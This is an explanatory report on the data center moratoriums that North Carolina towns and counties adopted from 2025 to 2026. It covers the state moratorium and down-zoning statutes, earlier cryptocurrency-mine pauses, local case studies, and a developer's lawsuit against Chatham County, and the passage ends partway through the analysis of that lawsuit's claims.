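# North Carolina's local data center moratoriums since February 2026

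## What a North Carolina county or town may pause, and for how long

Since February 2026, counties, cities and towns across North Carolina have temporarily stopped accepting or approving applications for new data centers. They range from Canton, a mountain town with a former paper mill site to redevelop, to Charlotte, the state's largest city. Thomae (2026) reported in *Data center moratorium fever for NC local governments* that places as small as Boiling Spring Lakes had done the same by June.

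A moratorium pauses certain development applications for a set period. State law gives local governments fairly broad authority to adopt one, but much less to turn it into a lasting restriction.

### Data centers and the routes to approval

A data center is a building or campus that houses computer servers with their power supply and cooling. The City of Charlotte's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) describes data centers as small as a closet of computer equipment in an office and as large as a "hyperscale" facility, a huge separate complex built for cloud or AI computing, usually with a power demand of 100 megawatts or more.

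A data center's size is usually measured by the most electric power it can draw at one time, in megawatts (MW). *North Carolina Moratoria* (2026), an inventory of the state's pauses up to April, includes an estimate by Jason Walker, the planning director of Watauga County, that small data centers use 1 to 10 MW, as much as 700 to 7,000 homes. At that rate, a 3 MW building uses as much power as 2,100 homes, a 100 MW facility as much as 70,000, and a 400 MW campus as much as 280,000. Walker put the water use of large facilities at 1.5 million gallons a day. Because data centers vary so much in size, local rules need a size threshold as well as a definition. Clay County, in the far west of the state, set its threshold at 2 MW, which is low enough to cover buildings much smaller than hyperscale data centers.

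Where a local government has zoning, its ordinance divides the land into districts and lists the uses allowed in each. If a district allows data centers as a by-right use, the owner needs permits from staff, who check the plans against written standards, but no vote by elected officials. Some uses need a special use permit, which a board grants case by case after a hearing on whether the project meets set standards. If the district does not allow the use at all, the owner has to ask elected officials for a rezoning, which would change the uses allowed on the land, and they can refuse.

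Elected officials have the least control over data centers allowed by right, because they don't vote on those projects. After Forsyth County rejected one data center, its staff reported that the rules allow data centers by right in many of the county's nonresidential districts (Montgomery, 2026, *After rejecting one data center, Forsyth County confronts a harder question*). A moratorium can still delay by-right projects by halting their permits. Gates County's *Data Center Moratorium*, for example, covers special use permits, rezonings, building permits (except for minor interior renovations) and any other approval the law requires for a data center.

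### The moratorium statute, G.S. 160D-107

North Carolina law expressly gives local governments the power to adopt moratoriums, in the General Assembly's *§ 160D-107. Moratoria*, usually cited as G.S. 160D-107 (G.S. stands for General Statutes). Not every state grants this power outright. Columbia Law School's *Local Moratoria Against Data Center Construction* recounts that Pennsylvania's supreme court held that the power to adopt zoning does not necessarily include the power to suspend it, while courts in Louisiana have relied on a city's general power to protect health and welfare.

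Under subsection (a), local governments "may adopt temporary moratoria on any development approval required by law," except to write new rules for residential uses. That exception does not cover data centers.

The same subsection sets no maximum length. The duration must be reasonable in light of the conditions that led to the pause, and may not exceed the time needed to "correct, modify, or resolve" them. Legislatures in other states have often set a maximum; Minnesota's is one year, which Columbia Law School describes as a common ceiling. In the mountain town of Clyde, an attorney named Lay told people who wanted a longer pause that case law and guidance from the General Assembly, the state legislature, limit a pause to roughly a year, but the statute contains no such limit. Charlotte's pause, as extended, may run until October 18, 2027, more than 16 months after it began. A local government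 does need a reason for the length it chooses, and a two-year pause to write a short set of noise standards would be hard to defend.

Under subsection (b), the hearing requirements depend on the length of the pause. For a pause of 60 days or less, the governing board must hold a hearing and publish notice in a newspaper at least seven days ahead. The board may skip this hearing if there is an imminent and substantial threat to public health or safety. For a pause of 61 days or more, the board must follow the ordinary procedure for changing development rules. The North Carolina General Assembly's *§ 160D-601. Procedure for adopting, amending, or repealing development regulations* requires notice once a week for two successive weeks, with the first notice 10 to 25 days before the hearing. The same procedure applies to an extension that takes a short pause past 60 days.

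Durham's May 2026 pause ran for 60 days, the most that the shorter procedure permits, according to slides that City of Charlotte (2026) staff showed a council committee on June 1. Few other pauses were for 60 days or less. The shorter procedure saves only three days of notice and one newspaper advertisement, so a board that expects to need more than two months has little reason to use it.

Subsection (c) lists projects that a pause cannot touch, again unless there is an imminent threat to health or safety:

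- a project with a valid building permit;
- a project whose special use permit application the local government has accepted as complete;
- development in an approved site-specific vesting plan, a plan that locks in the rules for one site;
- development on which the owner has already spent substantial sums in good-faith reliance on a valid approval;
- subdivision plats (maps that divide land into lots) that the local government accepted for review before it called the hearing on the pause.

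The list treats applicants unevenly. A company that needs a special use permit is exempt once its application is complete, even if the board has not yet held a hearing, but a company with a by-right project has to wait if it has applied for a building permit and not yet received it. Pending rezoning petitions are not on the list. A court is considering one developer's claim to an exemption in the suit against Chatham County.

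The ordinance that creates the pause must contain four statements, which subsection (d) sets out:

1. the problems that make the pause necessary, the alternatives the local government considered, and why it found them inadequate;
2. the approvals the pause covers, and how stopping them will help with those problems;
3. an end date, and why that length is reasonably necessary;
4. what the local government will do during the pause, and on what schedule.

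Any extension depends partly on the fourth statement. Under subsection (e), a local government may extend a pause only if it has taken "all reasonable and feasible steps" that it proposed in the original ordinance, and only if new facts and conditions warrant more time. It must then make all four statements again and name the new facts. In slides for an August 3 committee meeting, staff of the City of Charlotte (2026) paraphrased the first condition as a showing of "good-faith efforts" toward the goals of the pause. That standard is less strict than the statute's wording, because a city could try sincerely and still leave a feasible step undone.

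Anyone aggrieved by a pause may ask a court to block its enforcement. Under subsection (f), the court must expedite the hearing, and both trial and appellate courts must give the case priority. The local government must prove that it followed the required procedure. The drafting is slightly off, because the text refers to the procedural requirements "of this subsection," which has hardly any. *Hit the Pause Button*, a guide from the University of North Carolina School of Government, which advises local officials, applies the burden of proof to the statutory requirements for moratoria generally, and that is surely the sensible reading. It is less clear whether the local government must also prove that a pause's length is reasonable, since that is more a question of substance than of procedure.

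A developer can also claim under federal law that the pause is a "taking" of property, for which the Constitution requires compensation. In *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), the US Supreme Court declined to treat every temporary moratorium as a taking and left courts to weigh the circumstances of each case. Columbia Law School advises local governments to lower the risk with short pauses that apply only to future applications and allow exceptions for hardship. North Carolina's list of exempt projects already provides some of these protections.

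### Vested rights and permit choice

Two older protections for property owners limit what a pause can achieve. A vested right lets an owner finish a project under earlier rules once the owner has an approval or has spent money in reliance on one. Permit choice protects an owner at an earlier stage. If the rules change while a permit application is pending, the applicant may choose which version applies.

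If a company files a complete application before a pause takes effect, it keeps its "permit choice", the right to have the application judged under the old rules. The local government may set the application aside for a year, but the company can still choose those rules when processing resumes. The first advertisement for a long pause must appear at least ten days before the hearing, and a developer with finished plans can use those days to file. Applications for subdivision plats must be filed earlier, before the call for the hearing.

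The North Carolina General Assembly's *§ 160D-108. Permit choice and vested rights* has two further provisions that suit large projects. A developer that needs several local permits may have later applications judged under the rules in effect when it applied for the first, if it files them within 18 months of the first permit's approval. Erosion-control and sign permits do not count as the first permit, so a developer cannot lock in the rules with a trivial filing. On a site of 25 acres or more that has a master plan and will be built in several phases, approval of the first phase's site plan fixes the rules for the entire development for seven years. A data center campus with that approval can keep adding buildings through several pauses.

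Vested rights can expire. Unless a statute or local rule provides otherwise, a permit expires after one year if the work it authorizes has not substantially begun, and an unfinished project loses its vested rights if the owner voluntarily stops work for 24 months.

### The 2024 down-zoning law

In December 2024 the General Assembly passed Session Law 2024-57, a disaster relief act. Axios first reported that the act also changed zoning law. The change had nothing to do with data centers, but it has since become the main obstacle to permanent rules on them.

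Down-zoning ordinarily means moving land into a less intense category, from industrial to residential, say. State law had long barred one person from seeking the down-zoning of a neighbor's land without the neighbor's consent, but it left local governments free to act on their own initiative. The 2024 act removed that freedom. Now no zoning amendment that down-zones property may go forward without the written consent of every owner whose property it down-zones. The definition has three branches:

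- reducing the density of development that the land may hold;
- reducing the uses that the rules permit on it;
- creating a "nonconformity" outside residential districts, meaning a building, lot or use that no longer meets the rules.

The act took effect on December 11, 2024, and applies retroactively to amendments adopted after June 14 of that year. Ordinances that violate it are void.

If a county's industrial districts allow data centers by right, the commissioners would need the consent of every owner of industrial land to remove them, because doing so reduces the permitted uses. The UNC School of Government's *Limits on “Down-Zoning”* calls consent on that scale "nearly impossible." Charlotte's staff likewise told council members in their June slides that the law does not allow changes to current by-right classifications.

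The School of Government finds it unclear whether a local government down-zones land when it still allows a use but starts requiring a special use permit for it. Wider setbacks might count as a cut in density because they shrink the buildable part of a lot. Noise or lighting standards look safer on vacant land, where no building could become nonconforming. Conditional rezoning avoids the problem because the owner consents to site-specific terms in return for approval, but it helps only when the project needs a rezoning.

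Most of these restrictions don't apply to a pause, because it rests on a separate statute, needs no owner's signature, and doesn't change the list of permitted uses. A council can therefore stop all new applications for a year by a simple majority but still be unable to lawfully exclude a data center from land where the rules already allow one.

How much this restricts a place depends on what its ordinance said beforehand. Charlotte had already defined and regulated data centers, which made its position "trickier" than that of other municipalities, according to Axios' *Charlotte City Council will vote on 150-day data center moratorium* (2026). Most places on the Charlotte staff's list of earlier pauses had no definition. A town without one can argue that it is adding a use with conditions and taking nothing away. That argument is reasonable but could fail if the old rules would have allowed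 a data center under a broader category, such as an office or a warehouse, because a new, stricter category would then limit what the owner could do. The School of Government warns that amendments for new uses usually restrict them, and so "likely will be down-zonings."

The statewide consent requirement was unchanged through late June 2026, according to the North Carolina General Assembly's *Article 6*, the part of the zoning chapter that contains it. Forsyth County was still working within that requirement in September. Legislators have proposed local exceptions. Senate Bill 828 would restore down-zoning authority in Harnett, Lee and Sampson counties, according to the April 22 summary in the Legislative Reporting Service's *Development, Land Use and Housing*. LegiPlex's *North Carolina 2025-2026 Regular Session* summarizes Senate Bill 833, which would do the same for Charlotte, Mecklenburg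 County and the towns of Cornelius, Davidson and Huntersville by bringing back the old exception for changes that a local government initiates.

### Counties without zoning

A county can adopt a pause even if it has no zoning districts or use lists to amend, because G.S. 160D-107 applies to any development approval the law requires. Cherokee County, at the state's western tip, has no zoning and adopted a one-year moratorium in October 2023 on "high-impact" facilities, including cryptocurrency mines. After it expired, Commissioner Ben Adams asked the board of commissioners in January 2026 to renew it and add AI data centers. The board did not act, and the planning board has since taken on drafting an ordinance that would work without zoning.

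Neighboring Clay County adopted a freestanding ordinance on January 8, 2026, that prohibits commercial data centers with a peak demand of 2 MW or more. It has no end date, so it is a ban rather than a moratorium, and the rules on length and extension don't apply. The down-zoning law may not apply either. The School of Government thinks that law's limit probably covers only zoning ordinances, but it notes that one branch of the definition also mentions a "land development regulation," which a challenger could use to argue that the law applies.

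### A worked example: Kings Mountain

Kings Mountain, a small city west of Charlotte, already had one major data center, on Shelby Road, when its council voted 5-2 on February 24, 2026, to stop permitting new ones for 182 days. City leaders planned to study how data centers affect water supplies and energy use, according to WFAE's *Kings Mountain approves six‑month moratorium on new data centers* (2026). Henry Earle, the planning director, read the findings for Ordinance 26-11 into the record. They match the statute's four statements as follows.

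| Required statement | Kings Mountain's ordinance |
|---|---|
| Problem and alternatives | Numerous inquiries from developers; a 2021 development ordinance with no definition of a data center and no standards for location, buffering, lighting, noise, utility use or on-site power generation |
| Approvals covered | Permits for new data centers |
| End date and reason for the length | August 25, 2026, the date of the public hearing on new rules |
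| Actions and schedule | Five meetings of the Planning and Zoning Board, then text amendments (changes to the wording of the development rules) before the council on August 25 |

The schedule is strong because it ties the length of the pause to the work planned for each meeting, as the reasonableness test requires. The first row is weaker because *North Carolina Moratoria* lists no alternatives among the findings, although the statute requires the ordinance to name the alternatives the council considered and explain why they were inadequate.

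By the June 23 council meeting, Kings Mountain's staff had a draft ordinance with setbacks, sound limits, fuel storage rules and standards for power generation. They had also met with a data center company and with an elected official from Loudoun County, Virginia, the center of that state's data center industry. These details come from GatherGov's *Kings Mountain, North Carolina Development News* (2026), an automated meeting summary. But the legislature had taken up Senate Bill 730, which would set statewide standards for data centers, and staff did not want to finish a local ordinance that the state might soon override.

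On July 28, Earle, by then assistant city manager, presented the planning board's recommendation for a 12-month extension to the council. Cardinal & Pine's *A rural NC city delays its decision on data centers* describes an hour of debate. Councilman Scott Neisler opposed the extension on economic grounds and said the development proposed so far was well within what the city could supply. Councilwoman Heather Lemmond asked how close the city was to having its own ordinance. "If push comes to shove, we could have something in two to three months," Earle answered. No members of the public signed up to speak, and the council put off its decision until August.

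The pause remained in place. WSOC-TV's *Residents to weigh in on data center future at Kings Mountain forum* (2026) reports that by September 30 the city had a one-year pause in force and had called a public forum for the following Monday. If the year is counted from the original vote, it ends in February 2027, when Earle had said in July that the matter would return to the council.

The pending state bill and the rapid changes Earle described in how data centers get their power could plausibly count as new facts under the statute's test for an extension. The other half of the test is harder to meet. The city had promised text amendments by August 25, and its own staff thought they could finish them within a few months, so a developer could argue in court that the city didn't need to wait for the state legislature. But Earle told the council in July that an extension would not affect any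 data center inquiry then pending, which left nobody with an obvious reason to sue.

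## From cryptocurrency mines to the first data center pauses, 2023 to May 2026

Kings Mountain adopted a moratorium, as counties in the western mountains had done three years earlier for cryptocurrency mines. A cryptocurrency mine is a bank of computers that solve mathematical problems to verify transactions in a currency such as Bitcoin, and its owner earns new currency for the work. Like a data center, a mine is full of servers that draw large amounts of power and give off heat. The fans that cool a mine can be very loud.

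### The cryptocurrency pauses of 2023

By 2023 Cherokee County had three cryptocurrency mines, in Marble, Murphy and Ranger. The county had no zoning, so a company with the ordinary permits could build anywhere. Only the Marble mine had its machines indoors. The Cherokee Scout, the local newspaper, reported that people could hear the mine on Harshaw Road in Murphy for miles and compared it to a jet engine. In WHQR's *Cherokee County residents were upset about crypto mines* (2026), Rebecca Lash, whose neighborhood borders that mine, remembered the site as a quiet pasture with nothing in it but electric lines.

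Neighboring Clay County acted before Cherokee. Its commissioners paused commercial cryptocurrency mining in February 2022 and banned it that August. They had been watching Cherokee's trouble with noise, power use and waste, as Long reported in *Facilities considered detrimental to county's way of life*. In 2023, Buncombe, Henderson, Madison, McDowell and finally Cherokee adopted pauses.

Buncombe County, which surrounds Asheville, had no cryptocurrency mines, but Commissioner Terri Wells raised the matter with county staff after hearing about the noise in Murphy, according to Mountain Xpress' *Buncombe sets hearing to block crypto mines*. The board adopted a one-year pause on May 2, 2023. A year later it extended the pause to April 30, 2025, although 828newsNOW (2024) reported that the original had technically expired on May 1, days before the vote. A company with a finished application could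 have locked in the old rules during that gap, but none was waiting. Planning director Nathan Pennington thought land prices kept miners away.

The Buncombe pause ended in permanent rules, which commissioners approved unanimously on November 19, 2024, as the minutes from Buncombe County (2024) record. The rules prohibit cryptocurrency mining in every zoning district but allow data centers in four of them, under standards that Buncombe County's *Permitted Uses Text Amendments* (2024) sets out:

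- The developer must measure the noise at the site before building, and the data center may not exceed that level, or 55 decibels at the property line in any case.
- All operations must be inside a building, with cooling equipment and generators at least 100 feet from homes and residentially zoned land.
- Staff may not test generators between 8 p.m. and 8 a.m.

The standards apply at 5,000 square feet and above, and the county treats anything smaller as manufacturing. The state's down-zoning law took effect three weeks after the vote and applied retroactively to amendments adopted after mid-June 2024, including Buncombe's. The county's older zoning did not define cryptocurrency mining, so it is debatable whether the prohibition took away a use that landowners had before.

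Henderson County moved much faster, adopting a 60-day pause on May 1, 2023, and permanent rules on June 28, two days before the pause would have expired. Henderson County's *Minutes* (2023) show a 4-1 vote and no speakers at the hearing. The planning board had proposed keeping mines two miles from schools and 1,000 feet from homes, parks and places of worship, but commissioners applied the two-mile distance to all of them. They also dropped requirements on recycling and renewable energy, and a provision for cutting power to mines before homes in an emergency. The rules are close to a ban, because a mine would need at least 12 square miles around it without a house.

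Madison County's pause covered the widest range of facilities. The commissioners voted unanimously on June 13, 2023, to stop all "data processing facilities" for a year. The term included server farms like those of Apple and Google as well as cryptocurrency mines. Our Local Community Online's *Madison County Moratorium on Data Processing Facilities* traces the decision to the noise in Cherokee County. The year ended in June 2024, and the pause may have lapsed without a replacement, since *North Carolina Moratoria* lists no permanent rules that followed it.

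McDowell County's commissioners worried about noise, natural resources and the power grid. Conley reported in the local paper that they voted to extend their pause into May 2024. They adopted an ordinance prohibiting cryptocurrency mines before then, on January 8, 2024.

Cherokee County took the longest to act. Its commissioners first proposed a noise ordinance, which met a public outcry. They then appointed themselves the planning board and wrote a comprehensive plan, which they had to do before they could impose a pause. On October 2, 2023, they voted unanimously to stop "high-impact" facilities from opening or expanding for a year. Core Scientific, the owner of the Marble mine, called the measure "vague and over broad" and argued that it would block safety improvements the plant needed.

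That pause expired in October 2024, and nothing replaced it. At a later candidate forum, Commissioner Dan Eichenbaum said the county attorney had advised against rules that could set the county against billion-dollar corporations, the Cherokee Scout reported. Eichenbaum also doubted that enforcement would pay, giving the example of spending $600 to collect a $100 fine. Commissioner Cal Stiles added that an executive order from President Trump favoring the AI industry would probably override a local ordinance. Trump had not yet returned to office when the pause expired, so the order can explain at most why the board declined to try again in January 2026. Clay County, which evidently did not share that concern, banned data centers that same month.

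The Marble mine became an AI data center. Core Scientific signed a 12-year agreement to host computing for CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, and the Marble plant's 104 MW would supply more than a third of the contract, according to the Cherokee Scout. In 2025 the company submitted a site plan with more than 170 diesel generators. The nearby town of Andrews refused to take the plant's wastewater because the company had no environmental plan, WHQR reported. The county collected $268,000 in tax from the site in 2024, its last full year as a mine. Noise in the county had prompted its neighbors to write rules, but the county had none of its own when the AI data center arrived.

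### The surge of 2025

Mining had become less profitable since 2021, and many mining companies, like Core Scientific, were moving into AI. Much larger companies were also looking for land and power in North Carolina.

North Carolina has long had data centers, including Google's in Lenoir, which dates from 2007. By June 2026 at least 93 were operating, and developers had announced more than 20 new projects since the start of 2025, according to Carolina Public Press (2026), which attributes the surge largely to AI. Facilities vary widely in size, so the number of new projects doesn't show the scale of the growth. Axios reported that Amazon alone plans to spend $10 billion near Rockingham in Richmond County, which offered incentives to attract the project.

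Most of the rules left over from 2023 did not fit these projects. McDowell's ban covered only cryptocurrency mines, so the county later had to adopt a six-month pause for data centers, as The McDowell News reported in *Commissioners OK 6-month data center moratorium*. In July 2026 Henderson County's planners proposed adding data centers to the 2023 mining rules. Henderson County's *Request for Board Action* (2026) presents this as a clarification, on the ground that "data center" is now the better-known term. The change would be drastic because, besides the two-mile separation, the draft forbids operation from 9 p.m. to 6 a.m. and all day on Sunday, and few data centers could shut down every night.

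### The first data center pauses

*North Carolina Moratoria* supplies most of the dates and terms below. Chatham County, Kings Mountain and Rowan County also adopted pauses during these months.

| Place | Adopted | Length | What prompted it | Project pending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gates County | December 17, 2025 | 1 year | Reports of developers exploring the northeast of the state | None named |
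| Clay County | January 8, 2026 | No end date (a ban) | Power and water demand, noise, rural character | None named |
| Canton | February 11, unanimous | 12 months | Inquiries about the former paper mill | Inquiries only |
| Brevard | March 16 | 90 days | Past inquiries, and no standards for such facilities | None |
| Boone | March 23, 5-0 | 1 year | Public concern about water and infrastructure | None named |
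| Wendell | April 13 | To December 31, 2026 | No definition in the town's rules | None |
| Apex | April 14, unanimous | 12 months | Opposition to a proposed data center | Withdrawn before the vote |
| Clyde | April 16 | 12 months | Concern across the region | None, and no inquiries |
| Orange County | April 21 | 1 year | A staff study of power, water and land use | None named |
| Swain County | April 21, unanimous | 12 months | A crowded public meeting on March 31 | None named |
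| Watauga County | Hearing on April 21, adoption unconfirmed | 1 year proposed | Boone's vote | None named |

Gates County is on the Virginia border, at the opposite end of the state from the cryptocurrency mines. Its staff had heard only that developers were looking around the region. The county's moratorium ordinance schedules a year of work, from an impact study and public workshops to draft amendments and final hearings. The moratorium statute requires this kind of schedule.

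Clay County chose a ban, as it had with cryptocurrency. At its meeting, a speaker with a background in the field called the new data centers "resource hogs," according to Clay County Progress' *Board takes step to prohibit these kinds of commercial projects*. The ordinance cites G.S. 160D-701, a section of the state's zoning article, as the source of the county's power to adopt "land development regulation ordinances." That citation could hurt the county because it weakens the best argument that the down-zoning law does not cover the ban, which is that the ban is not zoning.

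### Canton and the paper mill

Canton's mill, which dated from 1908, closed in 2023, leaving a 185-acre site for redevelopment. Several companies then contacted community leaders about the site, according to WUNC's *Town of Canton is the latest to consider banning crypto mining* (2026), but none filed an application. In January 2026 the town board called a public hearing for February 11. The Town of Canton's resolution (2026) lists environmental resources, land-use compatibility and community character among the matters to study, and proposes considering amendments to the development ordinance.

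WFAE (2026) reported that emotions ran high at the hearing. The Board of Aldermen voted unanimously that night to stop new data centers, server farms and cryptocurrency mines for 12 months. The pause applies throughout the town, but The Smoky Mountain News described the mill site as its real target. Mayor Zeb Smathers acknowledged that a data center could bring a limited number of jobs and a larger tax base, but said the board saw a threat that was "dangerous, unpredictable, and disruptive."

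Two environmental groups, MountainTrue and the Southern Environmental Law Center, wrote in support. Their comment, which MountainTrue published, cited the earlier measures in Clay, McDowell, Cherokee, Buncombe and Madison counties as precedents. They argued that a data center would do little for the people hurt by the mill's closure and could keep the town from putting the site to a better use.

Marble gives that argument some support. The community lost hundreds of jobs when a thread factory closed in 2015, and Core Scientific's plant now occupies the building. In 2023, as a cryptocurrency mine, the plant employed just over 30 people full time, at an average wage of about $58,000. An AI data center might employ more, but probably not enough to replace a factory's jobs. The tax argument is stronger, because a data center's equipment is expensive and a town that has lost its mill needs revenue.

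### From Brevard to Watauga

Brevard followed in March with a 90-day pause, the shortest of these. The city manager said it would run through July, although 90 days from the vote falls in June. In Boone, Mayor Dalton George brought the issue to the council, and nearly 100 residents attended the meeting where the council voted. Six local governments then adopted pauses in nine days, from Wendell on April 13 to Orange and Swain counties on April 21.

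Apex, a suburb of Raleigh, was the only place in the table that had recently faced an actual proposal, a data center from Natelli Investments that residents opposed. By mid-March the developer had withdrawn and the town was preparing a one-year pause, according to the North Carolina League of Conservation Voters' post *Have Data Centers Hit a Tipping Point in NC?* Inside Towers' *Opposition to Data Centers Intensifies in North Carolina* also places the pause after the proposal. The council unanimously approved the pause on April 14 and set it to end on April 27, 2027. It bars staff from accepting, processing or approving applications anywhere in the town while the town studies water, power, backup generators, noise, traffic and land use.

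The Natelli project was already gone when Apex adopted its pause, so the pause did not stop it. NCLCV credits public opposition, though as an advocacy group it has a reason to. The prospect of a pause may also have discouraged the developer, but residents had made the project difficult before the council voted on anything.

The withdrawal also simplified the town's legal position. Because no application was on file, the council had no project to exempt, and a developer who returns after the pause will have to apply under whatever rules Apex has written by then.

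Joy Garland, the administrator of Clyde, a small town next to Canton, reported no inquiries from data center companies. Speakers at the town's hearing raised water use, noise, Duke Energy's rates and the small number of jobs. The town's pause covers expansions as well as new construction. The Smoky Mountain News counted Clyde as the fourth local government in Haywood County to take a position. County commissioners had begun looking at cryptocurrency rules in early 2023.

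Orange County limited its pause to large-scale data centers and similar operations, including cryptocurrency mines. Swain County adopted its pause three weeks after a meeting that drew about 140 residents. Thirty-four of them spoke, many about water and fisheries. The county's commissioners also created two committees of residents to guide the research and help shape an ordinance.

Watauga County, which surrounds Boone, held a hearing on April 21 on a one-year pause that its planning director had proposed. It is uncertain whether the commissioners adopted it. *North Carolina Moratoria* still listed the measure as pending at the end of April. In late August, The Paper's *Hildebran imposes 12-month data center moratorium after months of public concern* named seven counties with one-year pauses, but not Watauga. The omission is not conclusive, because the list is loose enough to include Clay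 County's permanent ban. Without a record of a vote, Watauga does not belong in a count of adopted pauses.

### Pausing before anyone applies

At the end of April, *North Carolina Moratoria* counted 13 measures in force, including Clay County's ban. It identified a live project in only two of those places, Chatham and Rowan counties. Elsewhere, officials were responding to inquiries, residents, or events in a neighboring county.

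Towns have a good legal reason to act that early. If a town has no applications, no developer can claim permit choice or an exemption from the pause. The town is also unlikely to face a lawsuit, because no company has yet spent money on a site there. But it has to write rules for a project nobody has described, so its limits may be too loose or needlessly strict.

Officials usually said, more simply, that their rules did not define data centers. Wendell's planners gave this reason in April. When Boiling Spring Lakes adopted its pause in June, town manager Gordon Hargrove told Carolina Public Press, "The primary reason is that our development ordinances do not address data centers." Hillsborough, the seat of Orange County, adopted a two-month pause on similar grounds, although it had received no requests and nobody spoke at the hearing. Mayor Mark Bell was also concerned that the town's water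 and sewer systems could not support a hyperscale data center.

The explanation is credible, but it is also the one a town's attorney would recommend, because a missing definition is easy to name in the findings that the moratorium statute requires and easy to correct. In Canton, the mayor's remarks suggest that the board objected to data centers themselves, not just to a gap in the ordinance.

Boone's staff made the most specific case. The nearest category in the town's rules was "Manufacturing, Other," which has standards for noise, dust, odors, visible emissions and electrical disturbance. According to the staff report (Town of Boone, 2026), the category was meant for plants that assemble or package goods and does not adequately account for the effects of data centers. That is a sound reason to write new standards. But if a developer could already have built a data center in Boone as "other"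 manufacturing, stricter standards could conflict with the down-zoning law.

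## The Chatham County moratorium and the developer's lawsuit

Chatham County, southwest of Durham, adopted its moratorium on February 11, 2026. Canton adopted one the same day, but had received only inquiries. In Chatham, a landowner called Eco TIP West wanted to build a 750 MW data center on industrial land where the county's rules already allowed one, and said it had spent more than $11 million on the project. It sued in April, and by mid-September a state judge had exempted it from the moratorium.

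Eco TIP West's *Complaint* (2026) is the fullest account of the dispute, but it gives only the developer's side. The county had not yet responded in court when North State Journal's *Chatham County faces lawsuit over data center moratorium* appeared, about a week after the filing.

### The zoning letters of October 2025

The site, TIP West, covers more than 400 acres of the Moncure Megasite, which state and county officials have promoted for large factories. It lies in the county's heavy industrial district, where "data processing, hosting and related services" is a by-right use if the property has public water and sewer. A 750 MW facility would draw as much power as 525,000 homes, based on the ratio of 700 homes per megawatt that Watauga County's planning director used. The plans include cryptocurrency mining.

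Duke Energy, the electric utility, studied the project's demand in January 2025 and placed it in line for power between 2028 and 2030. In September, Duke asked for proof that the zoning allowed a data center. Eco TIP's engineer, Mark Ashness, requested a zoning letter from the county on October 27. Two days later, Eco TIP's attorney, Patrick Bradshaw, told the county attorney by email that without a letter by 5:30 that afternoon, "we will lose our place in the queue."

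The county issued a "zoning interpretation" the same day, concluding that a data center on the site would need a special use permit unless the site was connected to public water and sewer, in which case it was allowed by right. Duke wanted to know which applied. On October 30 the water provider, TriRiver Water, confirmed that it could serve the property, and the planning director, Jason Sullivan, issued an addendum concluding that the data center was allowed by right.

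Eco TIP calls these two documents a zoning permit. Much of its case depends on whether they are a permit or only an answer to a question about the rules.

### From the January meeting to the vote

On January 20, 2026, the commissioners added a data center moratorium to the agenda at the start of their meeting. Five people spoke in favor of one during public comment. The county manager, Bryan Thompson, suggested a pause of six to eight months, and the board settled on a year. When asked about legal risks, Thompson said there would be none unless the county had "active applications or projects," and added, "We don't have that presently," according to Eco TIP. His answer may have been right about applications, since Eco TIP did not submit a site plan until three weeks later, but it is hard to defend with regard to projects, because he had taken a call about the project in October.

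Eco TIP alleges that the commissioners had already made the decision in private, recruited the speakers and deliberately did not tell the company. It makes most of these allegations "upon information and belief," the phrase lawyers use for what a client believes but cannot yet prove. According to its account of the meeting's video and transcript, Thompson thanked the board for telling staff about the item in advance, and staff had already started on a hearing notice and a draft ordinance. This supports only the weaker claim that the county prepared for the item before the meeting, which is lawful. The state's open meetings law does prohibit a majority of the board from deliberating privately, even by text message. Eco TIP asked for the commissioners' messages in March but had not received them when it sued.

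The board scheduled the hearing for February 11 because it did not want to wait for its regular meeting on February 16. That left 22 days, enough time to publish the two newspaper notices that a long moratorium requires.

Eco TIP counted 12 people who spoke for the pause at the hearing, four who spoke against it and three who took no position. Supporters worried about water, electricity, noise and the environment. INDY Week reported that the agenda also cited "considerable amounts of water and energy usage" and listed the uses the pause would cover, including AI computing, cryptocurrency mining, web hosting and genome sequencing.

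Kirk Bradley, Eco TIP's manager and a member of the University of North Carolina Board of Governors, told the commissioners that six months was enough time to write new rules. He also said the company's spending, by then $11.3 million, exempted it from any pause. Ashness said the data center would use less water than earlier activity on the same land. Bradshaw made most of the legal arguments that later appeared in the lawsuit.

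Michael Smith, president of the Chatham County Economic Development Corporation, a nonprofit that recruits employers and whose members the commissioners appoint, made the economic case. He said that homes make up 90 percent of the county's tax base, and that a new data center would bring $2 billion in investment and $12 million in additional tax revenue. The complaint gives no period for the $12 million. The figure is plausible for a good early year, since it would match one year of property tax at 60 cents per $100 of value if the county could tax the full $2 billion. Servers lose value quickly, so later years would bring in less unless the owner kept replacing them. The estimate also leaves out what the data center might cost the county.

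The speakers who took no position included Sarah Stevens of Duke Energy, which would sell the data centers their power. She said data centers pay the full cost of delivering power to their sites. Kyle Shipp, who has worked on data center construction for 15 years, expected the moratorium to pass and asked the board to keep it short, because uncertainty could deter other businesses.

After the last speaker finished, the commissioners unanimously approved the pause without discussing Eco TIP's request for an exemption. Chatham County (2026) announced the next day that the pause covered the county's unincorporated areas and would last until February 11, 2027, or until the county adopted new zoning rules, whichever came first. The board's chair, Amanda Robertson, said the county needed the time "to properly investigate and plan ahead."

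A week after the vote, staff took Eco TIP's site plan off a review agenda. The company asked again for an exemption on March 2. On March 17, the county attorney relayed the planning department's conclusion that the project was not exempt, without giving reasons. Eco TIP sued in Chatham County Superior Court on April 23.

### The claims against the pause itself

Two of the company's eight claims would void the moratorium for everyone. In one, the company makes several separate arguments that the ordinance does not meet the requirements of the moratorium statute, G.S. 160D-107.

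Eco TIP's weakest argument concerns the ordinance's wording. The statute lets a county pause development approvals, and Eco TIP argues that Chatham instead paused the "approval of new zoning regulation[s]." But in the sentence the company quotes, the pause expires by February 11, 2027, "or on approval of new zoning regulation[s]." The phrase most naturally describes a second way for the pause to end, which is how the county explained it in its announcement. Another sentence in the ordinance applies the pause to all development approvals.

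Eco TIP points out that the ordinance also mentions "permitting" and the "use" of property, and argues that courts must resolve such ambiguity in the landowner's favor. It relies on *Schooldev East v. Town of Wake Forest*, a 5-2 state supreme court ruling that the company's own law firm, Smith Anderson, won for a charter school developer. That rule helps Eco TIP only if the text is ambiguous, and although Chatham drafted it carelessly, what the county meant to stop is clear enough.

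The argument about alternatives is much stronger. The statute requires the ordinance to discuss them, but Chatham's, as Eco TIP quotes it, states only that the county looked for other solutions and "found none," without naming any alternative or giving a reason. The county could answer that staff had to approve any by-right project that met the existing standards, so only a pause could have prevented those approvals. That explanation is sensible, but the statute requires it to be in the ordinance.

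Eco TIP suggested changing the approval process for data centers while recognizing the company's rights. That is hard to reconcile with its argument that removing by-right status would be illegal down-zoning. The county could reply that, by Eco TIP's own argument, the alternative would be illegal and therefore inadequate.

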